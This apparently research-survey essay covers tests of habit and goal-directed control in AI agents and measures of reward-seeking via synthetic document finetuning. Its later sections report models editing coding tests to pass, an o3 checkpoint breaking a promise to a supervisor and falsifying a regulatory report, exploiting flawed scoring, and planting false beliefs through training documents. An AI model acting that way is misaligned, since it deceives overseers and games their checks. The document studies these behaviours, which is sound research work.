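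Moskovitz and colleagues call this contingency degradation, but they removed the reward for pressing instead of adding free rewards, so the agent could stop pressing just because it earned less. The agent's weights also kept changing during the 750 trials, so the result measures how quickly it relearned. Still, stored values alone wouldn't easily explain the effect of longer training. With a learning rate of 0.1, the stored value of pressing would be close to 0.5 well before the hundredth trial, and it would then take about as long to fall after 2,000 trials as after 100. The slower change after longer training fits better with a tendency that grows through repetition, which is how the agent's default network learns.

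### Agents as systems that would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. In one example, a mouse on a small, icy grid can step left or right to reach some cheese. If the ice were more slippery or the cheese were somewhere else, the mouse would choose differently, so it counts as an agent.

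Contingency degradation applies the same idea to a single change in what an action achieves. The definition covers many more changes, including ones nobody tries, but it doesn't specify how the system adapts. A model-free learner that slowly gives up an action after enough bad results would meet the definition, and it can also pass a degradation test.

Whether a trained network meets the definition depends on whether the system includes the training procedure. If Langosco and colleagues had trained their agent with the coin at the left-hand end, it would presumably have learned to run left, so the network and its training procedure together would have adapted. The finished network, with its weights fixed, ran past the coin when the coin moved. Someone who claims that such a network is an agent in this sense should therefore say whether the training procedure is part of the system. If it is,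 all the adapting may have happened before the network went into use.

### Reading a model of the world from an agent's choices

An agent that can reach many different goals must have learned something about how its world works. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a precise version of this claim in *General agents contain world models*. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use "world model" for many things, from video generators to learned simulators, but Richens and colleagues mean estimates, accurate to within a known error, of the probability that each action leads from one state to another. A model-based learner uses these probabilities to predict outcomes.

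Their proof assumes a world with finitely many states, in which the agent can get from any state to any other and the probabilities never change. The agent sees the complete state and doesn't choose at random. It also receives a goal, which may be a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching room 1 and then pressing B, or a choice between several such sequences. The theorem covers agents whose chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, for every goal with up to n sub-goals.

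The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose an experimenter wants to know the agent's estimate of the probability that food follows a press of A. She sets it a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways. It can press A first and then get food more than seven times in the next ten presses of A, or press B first and then get food at most seven times in ten presses of A. A competent agent first presses the button for the more likely alternative. She then repeats the test with other numbers in place of seven. If the true probability of food is 0.8, the chances of each alternative are as follows.

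| Number in the goal | Food more often than this | Food this often or less | Better bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.88 | 0.12 | More |
| 7 | 0.68 | 0.32 | More |
| 8 | 0.38 | 0.62 | This often or less |
| 9 | 0.11 | 0.89 | This often or less |

The best choice changes between 7 and 8, so the agent's first presses put the probability at roughly 0.7 to 0.8. Longer goals give a finer estimate. If P is the true probability, the error is at most:

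√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

A probability of 0.8 can be estimated to within 0.06 from an agent that achieves at least 90% of the best possible success on goals with up to 101 sub-goals. If the agent achieves only 10%, the same precision requires goals with up to 901 sub-goals.

The theorem does not extend to agents that only have to reach goals in one step. Such an agent can choose perfectly without its choices placing any limits on these probabilities, because it needs to know which action is best for each goal, but not how likely that action is to succeed. A devaluation test in which one press delivers the food immediately is a one-step task, so the theorem gives no reason to think that an agent that passes it has a predictive model.

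Richens and colleagues also tried the method on agents trained in a random world with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which broke the theorem's assumptions, but the average error in the recovered model was still low and fell as the agents mastered longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the proof to agents that sometimes choose at random, as long as δ is below one half. An agent that tossed a coin between the two alternatives would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, but we could learn nothing about the world from its choices.

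Cifuentes also covers worlds that the agent can't fully see. Oddly, the theorem can hold even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the true states. The agent must pick the more likely alternative with its first move, but after that it can move at random. It may achieve the goal without being able to tell. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, it might not need to know how the world works at all.

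The guarantee also depends on the agent's competence. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that when an agent falls short of the required standard, a different model of the world can fit its behaviour equally well. If an agent performs well only at a few crucial points, its choices reveal the probabilities there but not elsewhere.

Even a fully competent agent may not use a model to make its decisions. Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the agent's policy encodes a model, and *Math for AI safety* (2026) makes a similar point about an earlier theorem on causal models. Stored values can also encode a model. If an agent stores a separate value for every goal, its value for pressing A when the goal is to reach room 1 on the next step can be the probability that A leads there. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) uses this kind of information to recover how an environment works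 from the stored values of model-free agents. An enormous table that listed the right action for every goal would also satisfy the theorem, even though an agent using it would not predict anything when choosing.

The theorem is more relevant to devaluation than to degradation. Giving the agent a new goal through its input is much like devaluation, which changes what an outcome is worth. Degradation changes what the agent's actions achieve, which breaks the assumption that the probabilities stay the same. Richens and colleagues show that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals in a familiar one. An agent could therefore respond correctly to every new goal and still keep pressing a button that no longer has any effect.

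## Testing a language-model agent

A brief search found no published devaluation test on a language-model agent. Schulz and Scheuber proposed a design for one in November 2026, but nobody has run it. They are interested in compulsive behaviour in people. In 2011, Gillan and colleagues told patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder that some outcomes they had learned to earn were now worthless. The patients kept responding for those outcomes more often than healthy participants did. Psychologists disagree about whether such patients have weak goal-directed control or unusually strong habits. The proposed experiment would show which of these is enough to produce the behaviour in a machine, but it could also be used simply to find out how an agent chooses its actions.

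### A proposed protocol

Schulz and Scheuber give only an outline, so the task here is an illustration. The agent reads a cue word and replies with a command. After "amber", the command K earns a triangle, and after "slate", the command P earns a square. Each shape is worth one point. The agent loses a tenth of a point for every command but nothing for replying "wait". Without this penalty, an agent would lose nothing by continuing to collect triangles after they became worthless, and its persistence would be hard to interpret.

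1. *Train identical copies for different lengths of time.* The copies learn only from the points they earn. One stops soon after it performs well, and the other continues for much longer. Saving the model at several stages costs little and avoids relying on just two points in training. The briefly trained copy should also get extra training on an unrelated task, so that both copies have had the same amount overall.

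2. *Make one outcome worthless.* The experimenter can tell the agent in its context that triangles are now worth nothing. Or she can change their value silently in a separate phase of training, for example by letting the agent take either a triangle or a square and giving a point only for squares. "Amber" and K should not appear in this phase, because the agent could then learn directly that K no longer pays. Another copy goes through the same phase with worthless squares, as a comparison.

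3. *Check that the agent registered the change.* The experimenter offers it the two shapes in a format it hasn't met before. She can do this with a duplicate of the agent, so that the check doesn't affect the test.

4. *Test without feedback.* The weights stay fixed, and the agent sees no shapes or points after its commands. Each trial starts a new conversation, so that the agent can't copy its own earlier replies. If the experimenter announced that triangles were worthless, every conversation has to include the announcement.

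5. *Test separately what the agent knows.* She asks another duplicate which command earns which shape.

6. *Silence the pathway from cue to command.* She suppresses the activity inside the network through which "amber" triggers K directly, then repeats the test.

The two methods in step 2 could give different results. Telling the agent guarantees that it has the information, but it may stop using K simply because it follows hints in its instructions. The silent method is closer to what happened to the Cambridge rats, but reward training adjusts what the model writes, so the model may learn to write "square" in the new phase without treating triangles differently anywhere else.

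Schulz and Scheuber cite an experiment by Olsson and Phelps in which people learned in different ways to expect a shock after seeing a face. Some got the shock themselves, some watched another person get it, and some were only told about it. All three groups reacted with fear when they could see the face. When it appeared too briefly for them to see consciously, the people who had only been told about the shock didn't react. An agent's behavior might also depend on how it learned something. If it registers both versions of the change but gives up K only when someone tells it about the triangles, it fails the second of the five requirements, that an action changes no matter how the agent acquired the belief.

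Training a language model with rewards and penalties is already practical. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, describes how Han and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, to move through a maze of emojis. One emoji earned a reward, another a penalty, and a third a small penalty at each step. The model read which emojis lay next to it and replied with a compass direction. Han and colleagues chose emojis with no good or bad associations, and compared the trained model with the same model before training. An experimenter could turn this into a devaluation test by making the rewarded emoji worthless while the model is outside the maze, then returning the model to the maze and checking whether it still heads for that emoji.

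### What each explanation predicts

Schulz and Scheuber derive different predictions for an agent that keeps responding for a worthless outcome, depending on why it does so.

| Test | Weak goal-directed control | Excess habit |
|---|---|---|
| Compare brief and long training | Persists about as much after either | Persists only after long training |
| Ask which response earns which outcome | Knows little | Knows well |
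| Silence the cue-to-response pathway | Still persists | Stops responding for the worthless outcome |

An agent with weak goal-directed control has a poor record of what its responses earn. It may register that triangles are worthless, but it doesn't connect this with K. An agent with excess habit knows what its responses earn, but the link from "amber" to K is strong enough to override that knowledge. When the link is inactive, the knowledge can control the choice again. This experiment wouldn't distinguish excess habit from a habit that grows through repetition and stores no values, because both lead to the same predictions.

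An agent could also fit neither column, for example if it persists only after long training but has also forgotten what K earns. Further training can make a network lose knowledge, and that loss might explain the persistence. Testing the agent on unrelated tasks would show whether the loss was general.

Silencing the pathway is the most informative step and probably the hardest. It works only if the experimenter can tell the habitual part of the network from the goal-directed part, and Schulz and Scheuber say this is rarely possible in current networks. Experiments by Arghal and colleagues suggest that this concern is justified. They tried to change their maze agent's moves by replacing some of its internal activity with activity from a maze in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. The agent's choices changed only when they replaced activity in every layer at once, and only at certain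 points in the text.

Williams reports a similar difficulty in work by Gilg and colleagues, who found a pattern of activity that tracked which tasks a model preferred. Strengthening the pattern made Gemma-3-27B choose tasks it would otherwise have avoided, but had no effect on a larger Qwen model. Removing it left the normal choices almost unchanged. A model therefore doesn't always rely on a pattern that can control its choices.

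If goal-directed control is weak, silencing the pathway from "amber" to K should make no difference, but an experimenter who silenced the wrong part of the network would get the same result. She therefore needs independent evidence that she has found the pathway before she treats a lack of effect as evidence of weak goal-directed control.

### When the pattern comes from the training text

Suppose the copy with long training keeps using K and the copy with brief training stops. Textbooks describe habits this way, so the model may only be continuing a familiar kind of text. Schulz and Scheuber propose two checks for this, depending on whether the relevant experience is in the model's context or in its weights.

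If the experience is text in the agent's context, the check is a *forecast*. The experimenter shows the text to at least two models from other developers, tells them what she will measure, and asks them to predict the result, once for a person who has read the text and once for a model. She repeats the request in several wordings and asks whether the models already know of the experiment. She also decides beforehand how close a prediction must be to count as a match. Models from the agent's own developer are unsuitable because they may share its weights, which could explain a correct prediction.

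If the forecasts correctly predict both the direction and the size of an effect, the experiment can't show whether the agent used the claimed process or continued the text. The agent may still have the process, since a goal-directed agent would also do what everyone expects. If the forecasts miss an effect that persists across repeated runs, the experimenter has a reason to look inside the network, but doesn't yet have evidence of goal-directed control or habit.

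Schulz and Scheuber tried the procedure on a study in which GPT-4 scored as more anxious on a questionnaire after reading trauma stories, and less so after relaxation exercises. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B what a person would score. All three said they didn't know the study, but they predicted the rise and the fall, and the size of each. But when the researchers ran the experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 itself, its score fell further after the relaxation texts than any of the forecasts had predicted.

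If the experimenter in the illustrative task announced that triangles were worthless, a forecast would almost certainly succeed, because nearly any model would predict that a sensible reader would stop paying to collect them. By this standard, an agent that stops after the announcement provides very little evidence about how it chooses.

If the experience is in the weights, other models can't read it. The experimenter can instead test a *told copy*, which is the same model before the extra training, with a description of that training in its context. The description might say that the agent has answered "amber" with K 50 times, or 50,000 times, and earned a triangle each time. If the told copy also persists when told of 50,000 repetitions but not when told of 50, reading about the training is enough to produce the pattern. If it doesn't, the experimenter can conclude that the training produced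 something the description didn't, but only after showing on a separate task that the told copy can use such descriptions. Even then, the result is weaker evidence than a missed forecast, because reading and training may affect a model differently.

Schulz and Scheuber don't count a result in favour of an explanation if the forecasts predicted it, but they do count a result against an explanation that predicted something else. This rule protects against false claims but also rejects some true ones, and nobody has measured how often it does either. Among 43 published studies that applied psychiatric terms to machines or produced comparable states in them, none checked its results with a forecast or a told copy.

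Comparison with a told copy does not rule out the possibility that reward training may have strengthened a character the model learned from text, such as a compulsive gambler or a creature of habit. The experimenter can ask a copy without the reward training to play that character and see whether it behaves the same way. She can also shift the internal activity that determines which character the model adopts, as Williams suggests for tests of pleasure and displeasure. If the persistence comes and goes with the character, it is probably part of the role. Of the controls that Schulz and Scheuber suggest, the most decisive is to run the same training on a network that has never learned from text and so has no characters to draw on.

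Instructions can also produce the behaviour under study. Schulz and Scheuber cite an experiment in which chatbots bet on a losing slot machine. In half the versions, the instructions said that the machine might have hidden patterns, and the chatbots showed the strongest illusion of control in those versions.

### Wording and repeated runs

Changing only a test's story can make it much easier or harder. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) had models choose a potion to make and then discover which ingredients it needed and in what order. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the recipe right on 7% of learning trials. With the same rules, it succeeded on 45% when the potions became acrobatic moves and the ingredients became actions such as "arch" and "tuck", and on 17% when invented words were used for everything. Testing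 only one version would have badly misjudged what the model could do.

Invented names also help because the model can't have read about the task under those names. It might still recognise a devaluation test from the task's structure, so it is best to use several stories, including some in which a worthless outcome calls for an unusual response. For example, the agent might have to give a third command to refuse a triangle, instead of just waiting.

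The results depend on the randomness setting too. A *temperature* of zero removes most of the randomness from a language model's choice of words. Molinaro and colleagues also tested Centaur, a model fine-tuned on psychology experiments to predict people's choices. It chose the same potion as on the previous trial 35% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 99% of the time at a temperature of zero. The second result looks a lot like a habit, even though the task and the model's training were the same.

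Each trial needs many repetitions at a stated temperature. The training also needs repeating, because a thousand replies from one trained copy measure that copy's behaviour precisely but don't show whether another training run would produce the same behaviour.

### Having an ability and using it

An agent may keep using K because it doesn't know that triangles are worthless, because it knows this but can't work out what follows, or because it can work this out but doesn't. Schulz and Scheuber distinguish an *ability*, what a machine can do when the situation calls for it, from a *disposition*, what it does when its abilities are intact. After a silent devaluation, the experimenter could ask a duplicate of the agent what someone who wants points should do after "amber", without reminding it about the triangles. If the duplicate recommends waiting while the original still uses K, the original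 has an ability that it isn't using.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, found a way to measure such a gap. They use "goal-directedness" for the tendency to use one's resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. This differs from the psychologists' sense, since an agent that worked thoroughly out of habit could score well. Their measure is:

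GD = (R − R₀) / (R_c − R₀)

R is the agent's average result, R₀ is the average result of choosing at random, and R_c is the result the agent would get if it used its abilities fully. A score of 1 means full use, and a score of 0 means the agent did no better than chance.

In one task, the agent had up to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high, and had to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but every measurement contained some error. With five blocks, two picked at random make a tower of 15 cm on average, and the best two make one of about 17.5 cm. Suppose an agent that measured as well as it could would average 17.2 cm, but this one averages 16.1 cm. It gains 1.1 cm over random choice, out of a possible 2.2 cm, so its score is 1.1 / 2.2 = 0.5.

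To find R_c, Everitt and colleagues first asked each model only to estimate the height of a single block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 choices of blocks with errors of that size. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each task 30 times at each number of blocks.

Every model measured each block fewer times when it needed the heights for a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take several measurements, but went ahead after measuring each block once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. GPT-4o could build a specified arrangement almost perfectly, but did no better than the other models when it also had to work out which arrangement to build. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, though it still fell well short of what it could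 do. Longer context did not explain the difference.

These models are old, so the scores are a poor guide to current agents, but the method still works. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have learned during training to finish quickly or keep their answers short. A model that stops measuring early might then be effectively pursuing a different outcome. An agent that keeps collecting worthless triangles could also be pursuing a different outcome, for example if it has learned that replying with a command is more helpful than waiting.

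### What language models have done in related tests

Schulz and Scheuber describe the experiment closest to contingency degradation, which Schulz ran on pairs of identical copies of a small language model. Both copies in a pair carried out the same actions and received the same number of rewards, but only one copy's rewards depended on what it did. In all sixteen pairs, the copy with control later learned a new task faster. If control made no difference, this would happen by chance about once in 65,000 experiments. So the contingency between action and reward can have a lasting effect on a language model. But the experiment didn't test whether the agent would give up an action that no longer made a difference, and it had no told copy.

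Much of the earlier evidence comes from the two-step task. Schulz and Scheuber cite a 2023 study by Binz and Schulz in which GPT-3 showed signs of planning with a model of its actions' outcomes. *CogBench* (2024), a collection of psychology experiments for language models, uses the same method. The language model chooses where to look for treasure over 20 rounds, and researchers normally run the task 100 times to score how model-based its choices are.

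Each run contains only about six rare transitions, so a single run provides very little evidence. More runs make the score more precise, but an agent with stored predictions could still pass, and so could Akam and colleagues' agent that used the last reward as a cue. The task is also so well known that a model's training data may include detailed descriptions of it. A high score from a newer model would be stronger evidence of planning if the transitions sometimes reversed and the story were new.

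Centaur's choices are even harder to interpret, because it could show people's usual mixture of model-based and model-free choices simply by being good at predicting people.

Arghal and colleagues give more direct evidence that a language-model agent uses information about its goal. They rotated and reflected their mazes, and swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes significantly affected GPT-OSS-20B's performance. An agent that always headed right, like the one in CoinRun, would have struggled. But the researchers hadn't trained GPT-OSS-20B on these mazes, so it had no practised route for the changes to disrupt, and the experiment didn't test whether it could overcome a habit.

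The researchers also trained classifiers to read the agent's view of the maze from its internal activity. Using activity from before the agent started reasoning in words, the best classifier identified about 70% of squares correctly. It usually placed the goal close to its true position, even in the largest mazes. A second set of classifiers used activity from just after reasoning to predict the agent's next move, and was right 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Using activity from before reasoning, they predicted all of the next five moves correctly only 7% of the time, but guessing would succeed 0.1% of the time.

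An agent can also make a wrong move for a good reason if it is mistaken about where things are. On average, 58% of the agent's wrong moves would have been right on the map the researchers read from its activity. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of its errors came from an inaccurate picture of the maze. That is plausible, but the researchers' maps were also inaccurate, and a wrong move will sometimes be right on a faulty map by luck. In the smallest mazes, 97% of all moves were right in the real maze but 90% were right on the map, so the map was missing something the agent used.

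### Staying with a goal too long

Molinaro and colleagues also tested models on a game that Holton and colleagues designed to study how people stick to their goals. The player fills fishing nets with crabs, octopuses or fish. On each turn, the game offers a different amount of each animal. Choosing the same animal again adds to the net, while choosing another empties it first. A full net earns a point. The offers sometimes change suddenly, so the player can sometimes do better by abandoning a partly full net.

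The researchers scored each player by how much better switching had to be before the player was as likely to switch as to stay. An ideal player would score zero, and a positive score means staying too long. Each model played 40 times.

| Player | Average persistence score | Average nets filled |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.17 | 38.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 | 39.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 | 34.1 |
| GPT-5 | 4.55 | 36.7 |
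| Centaur | −1.68 | 20.1 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed animals in only 10 of its 40 games, and only once in each, so the researchers couldn't calculate its score. Centaur switched too readily and often gave answers that weren't among the options.

Persistence here differs from persistence after devaluation because a full net still earns a point, the player sees the current offers on every turn, and nobody has trained the model to catch a particular animal. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it may have stayed too long because it didn't compare the options carefully. A model might also have picked up people's reluctance to waste what they have collected. Holton and colleagues had published their data, so Molinaro and colleagues can't rule out that Gemini 2.5 Pro resembled people because it had trained on those people's answers.

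Agents may also merge an old goal with a new one. *Technical Report* (2025) tested language-model agents for goal drift in simulations where they managed a share portfolio and their goal switched along the way, for example between making profits and keeping emissions low. At the end, the researchers asked the agents what their goal was. When the goal switch was the only pressure, agents that had drifted almost always described a mixture of the two goals. GPT-4o mini was the only model that ever named the competing goal alone. An agent that keeps buying the old kind of share may therefore be pursuing a compromise rather than acting from habit. Asking the agent about its goal is an easy way to check, although its answer may not describe what determines its choices.

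### Agents with a separate habit module

In most language models it is hard to find a habitual pathway, but designers can build one. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* describes an agent that simulates people's daily lives. Its habit module contains pairs of cues and actions, which a language model selects to suit a character from a list of 571 everyday habits. Its goal-directed module predicts what each possible action would lead to and rates the result against the current goal. The agent then takes the action with the highest value of:

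U = wQ + (1 − w)H

Q is the action's value for the goal and H is the strength of the habit, both between 0 and 1. The weight w is how much the character usually relies on goal-directed control. This reliance falls when the character is stressed or tired or has too much to think about.

Suppose the character always turns on the television when she enters the living room, with a habit strength of 0.8. Tonight she wants to sleep, so the television has a goal value of 0. Going to bed has a goal value of 0.6 and a habit strength of 0. If w, the weight on goal value, is 0.7, the television scores 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 and bed scores 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, so she goes to bed. If stress halves w to 0.35, the television scores 0.52 and bed scores 0.21, so she turns on the television even though she gains nothing from it.

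Such an agent would be good for testing the protocol because the experimenter knows the right answer in advance. The stressed character should persist after devaluation, still know what the television leads to, and go to bed as soon as the experimenter switches off the habit module. Any other result would mean the tests are faulty. Experimenters can't use the agent to compare brief and long training, though, because its habits come from a list rather than from practice.

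## Changing a model's beliefs by training and watching what it does

An experimenter can tell a language model about a change or reward it in a separate phase of training. They can also try to change what the model believes by *synthetic document finetuning*. Another language model writes thousands of news articles, memos and textbook pages set in a world where some claim is true. The model under study then learns to predict the words in these documents, which is how it learned most of what it knows. Afterwards it often behaves as if the claim were true, even though nothing in its context mentions the claim.

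Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, used such documents to test whether a model acts on what its developers want or on what its grader rewards. A *grader* is the automated process that scores a model's outputs during training. A model may write honest, working code for either reason, and nobody can tell which as long as the developers want the same code that the grader rewards. The agent that ran past the coin posed the same problem. Højmark and colleagues call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that it acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards, and they measure this by changing those beliefs.

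### Why one belief is not enough

Suppose the documents describe a grader that prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, to longer for-loops. After training on these documents, the model writes more comprehensions. It may be trying to please the grader, but it may also have inferred that users want comprehensions too, which Højmark and colleagues call *belief transfer*. In a shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the team also raises the possibility that the training simply made comprehensions more salient.

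Their first attempts failed because of belief transfer. They had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about an invented EU law that required comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership would want to comply with the law, and wrote comprehensions. Its behaviour shifted by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described, so they couldn't tell from the shift whom the model was trying to please.

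### The paired design

The solution is to teach two conflicting preferences at once, and to train a second copy of the model on the reverse.

1. *Choose two authorities and two incompatible options.* One authority is the grader, and the other might be users, OpenAI's leadership or the invented EU law. The options might be comprehensions and loops, or double and single quotation marks, which make no difference to whether the code works.

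2. *Write the documents.* Højmark and colleagues used about 4,600 for each authority's preference. The documents describe what the authority wants but never how AI models respond, because a model could imitate that.

3. *Train two copies.* One copy learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops. The other learns the opposite. Each reads the same amount about both authorities.

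4. *Ask each copy directly who prefers what.* This checks that it learned the facts.

5. *Give both copies a task that the documents didn't train, and compare them.* The task mentions neither preference.

The measure is the difference between the two copies:

Gap = R(G prefers f, D prefers not-f) − R(G prefers not-f, D prefers f)

G is the grader, D is the other authority and f is one of the options, such as comprehensions. R is the share of a copy's answers that use f. If 70% of the first copy's programs use comprehensions and 30% of the second copy's do, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour.

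A model that wants to serve users can no longer do that by following the grader, because it has learned that users want the opposite. The effect of salience should also cancel out, since both copies have read about each option equally often. A gap of zero is harder to interpret, because the model may be ignoring both the grader and the users or giving them equal weight.

A model's aims can distort its answers to the direct questions in step 4, which check what it believes. After paired training, the model that pleased OpenAI's leadership correctly reported the EU law's preference only 27% of the time. When the researchers trained it on the EU documents alone, it was right every time. In some of its wrong answers, it recalled both preferences, then gave the answer it predicted the leadership would like.

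### Models with a known disposition

Højmark and colleagues tested the method on models whose preferences they had set by training. They used three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and trained one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the gaps favoured the authority that each version was trained to please. For the version trained to please the grader, the gap was 81 points when the grader and users disagreed about comprehensions.

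On three other sets of tasks, however, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to the version, not the method, because the original model already favoured the grader and the training to please users had worked least well. That is plausible, since the gap had still moved towards users compared with the original model. But it suggests that the change in the gap from one version of a model to another is more trustworthy than the size of the gap in any single version.

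They also used models trained by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Redwood had rewarded gpt-oss-120b for passing coding tests without checking how it did so, and the model learned to edit the tests. Its average gap in the grader's favour on comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. For a similar pair based on Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 points to 15, which fits Redwood's impression that Kimi K2.5 had absorbed the training less. The training seems to have taught gpt-oss-120b something broader than a habit of editing test files, because that habit alone wouldn't make a model change how it builds lists when it learns what graders like.

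### A model that breaks its promise

The main experiment used four *checkpoints*, copies saved at different points in a training run of OpenAI's o3 model. The run was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints, whichever authority the grader was compared with. Gaps between the other authorities changed much less. The growth in the grader's favour was clear on some sets of tasks and uncertain on others.

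Højmark and colleagues then tested honesty instead of coding style. In one task, the model needs a certain tool to finish a program, but it can get access rights only by promising a supervisor never to use that tool. One copy of each checkpoint had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise in about 300 attempts.

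| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The researchers prefer to compare odds rather than rates when they average over many tasks, because a rate already near 0 or 100% can't move much closer to that limit. The contrast between the checkpoints is even greater when measured in odds. The odds of a broken promise were about twice as high in one early copy as in the other, but about 68 times as high in one late copy as in the other.

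The late checkpoint already broke its promise about as often before it read the documents, so they didn't make it dishonest. The big change was the fall to 9% in the copy that learned that the grader rewards honesty. In the early checkpoint, both copies broke the promise much less often than before. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much about honesty made both copies more honest. If they had tested only the copy that learned that the grader rewards finishing, they might have concluded that the early checkpoint acts against what its grader rewards. They found a similar pattern in a task where the model could avoid bad consequences only by falsifying a regulatory report.

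Each rate comes from a single round of training on the documents. When the researchers repeated one round five times with a smaller model, the results stayed within 6 points of one another, although the rounds shared more than 80% of their documents. Variation of that size couldn't explain the 78-point gap, but it makes the 16-point gap less certain.

The late checkpoint might also make more use of the documents. All four checkpoints recalled the grader's preference almost perfectly when asked directly, but later checkpoints mentioned the documents' claims more often in their reasoning while they worked. On the coding-style tasks, the gap still grew when the researchers counted only answers whose reasoning recalled the claims correctly. This is weak evidence against this explanation, because on ten of the 14 sets of tasks, at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers met that condition.

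A more serious worry about the coding-style results is that the paired design may not fully prevent belief transfer, because a model that thinks only of the grader's preference could still assume that users share it. In the four sets of tasks where the researchers checked, they found hardly any mentions in the models' reasoning of what users or the leadership wanted or what EU law required. In one published example from the honesty task, the late checkpoint recalled both preferences and then broke its promise, but the researchers picked that example by hand.

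### How this compares with the animal tests

The rats in Cambridge learned that a food was bad while the lever was out of reach, and the copies of o3 likewise learned something new away from the task. In both experiments, the evidence is a difference between two groups that had much the same experience. But the documents change the model's belief about which action earns the grader's approval, and presumably not how much, if at all, the model values that approval. The method is therefore closer to contingency degradation than to devaluation, although it reverses the link between action and outcome instead of removing it.

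This experiment also avoids the main weakness of degradation tests, that the agent can relearn from the free rewards. The copies of o3 didn't practise the task while they learned from the documents, and they received no rewards during the test. If the model broke promises purely out of habit, both copies would break them equally often. The 78-point gap is therefore good evidence that the late checkpoint's action depends on what it believes the action will bring about.

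A small gap is much weaker evidence of habit. The early checkpoint may have given the grader's approval less weight, or it may not have recalled the documents during the task.

A devaluation test would need different documents, perhaps ones describing a grader that has the same preferences as before but whose scores no longer affect the model. If the model stopped trying to please that grader, it had probably sought approval only as a means to something else. Højmark and colleagues' measure doesn't distinguish this from seeking approval for its own sake.

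### How deeply models hold such beliefs

The method works only if the copies believe what the documents describe. In this research, "believe" usually means only behaving as if something were true, but that behavior can be shallow or deep. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, taught the language model Llama 3.3 70B various false facts, one at a time. One was that cakes normally bake at 450°F, when the real figure is about 350°F. They then asked the model for things that depended indirectly on the baking temperature, such as code for a smart oven or an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget.

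Models trained on documents generally used the false facts in such tasks. They mostly stuck to these claims when the researchers warned that their training had included something false, and when another model argued against the claims over four turns. Models given the claims only in their instructions also used them, but often abandoned them when challenged.

Training on documents worked less well for claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model taught that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that asserted it. In a smaller model, classifiers applied to its internal activity could also distinguish most of the instilled falsehoods from truths, though not the most plausible ones. Slocum and colleagues note that this needn't mean the model disbelieved the falsehoods, because the documents'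 unusual style could also have affected its internal activity.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, looked for a more direct sign of disbelief by measuring how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in a model's internal activity as it processed an answer based on a false fact. In versions of the small model Qwen3-8B trained on documents that taught a false fact, the words appeared for false facts in general but not for the one taught. The training also made these models worse at telling real things from invented ones. Højmark and colleagues didn't check broadly for side effects like this.

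Instilled beliefs can also affect behaviour outside the situations used in training. *Propensities Please* (2026) reports that an instilled belief changed a model's behaviour in scenarios the documents hadn't described, but not where the belief didn't apply. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) used conversations with a counsellor instead of documents. The beliefs persisted when the models took on other roles, and they affected unrelated tasks. For example, after being told that an answer was wrong, models with one negative belief were 9 to 14 points more likely to stop than models with its positive counterpart. Some other effects didn't depend on which negative belief a model had, and one went against the prediction.

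Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, give the best reason for caution. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented exploiting flaws in a task's scoring as an acceptable way to help developers find those flaws. The model then endorsed such exploits, even when challenged. Next they rewarded it for exploiting flawed coding tests. Models that learn to do this often start to misbehave in other ways. A line in the prompt calling the exploits acceptable prevented this wider misbehavior, but the documents did not, and the model misbehaved more than one that hadn't been trained on them.

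In another experiment, Jose and Stastny used documents that linked exploiting flaws with judging actions by their consequences. After the same reward training, the model did reason more about consequences when judging actions. They conclude that documents can create a new association but, at the scale they tried, can't override an old one.

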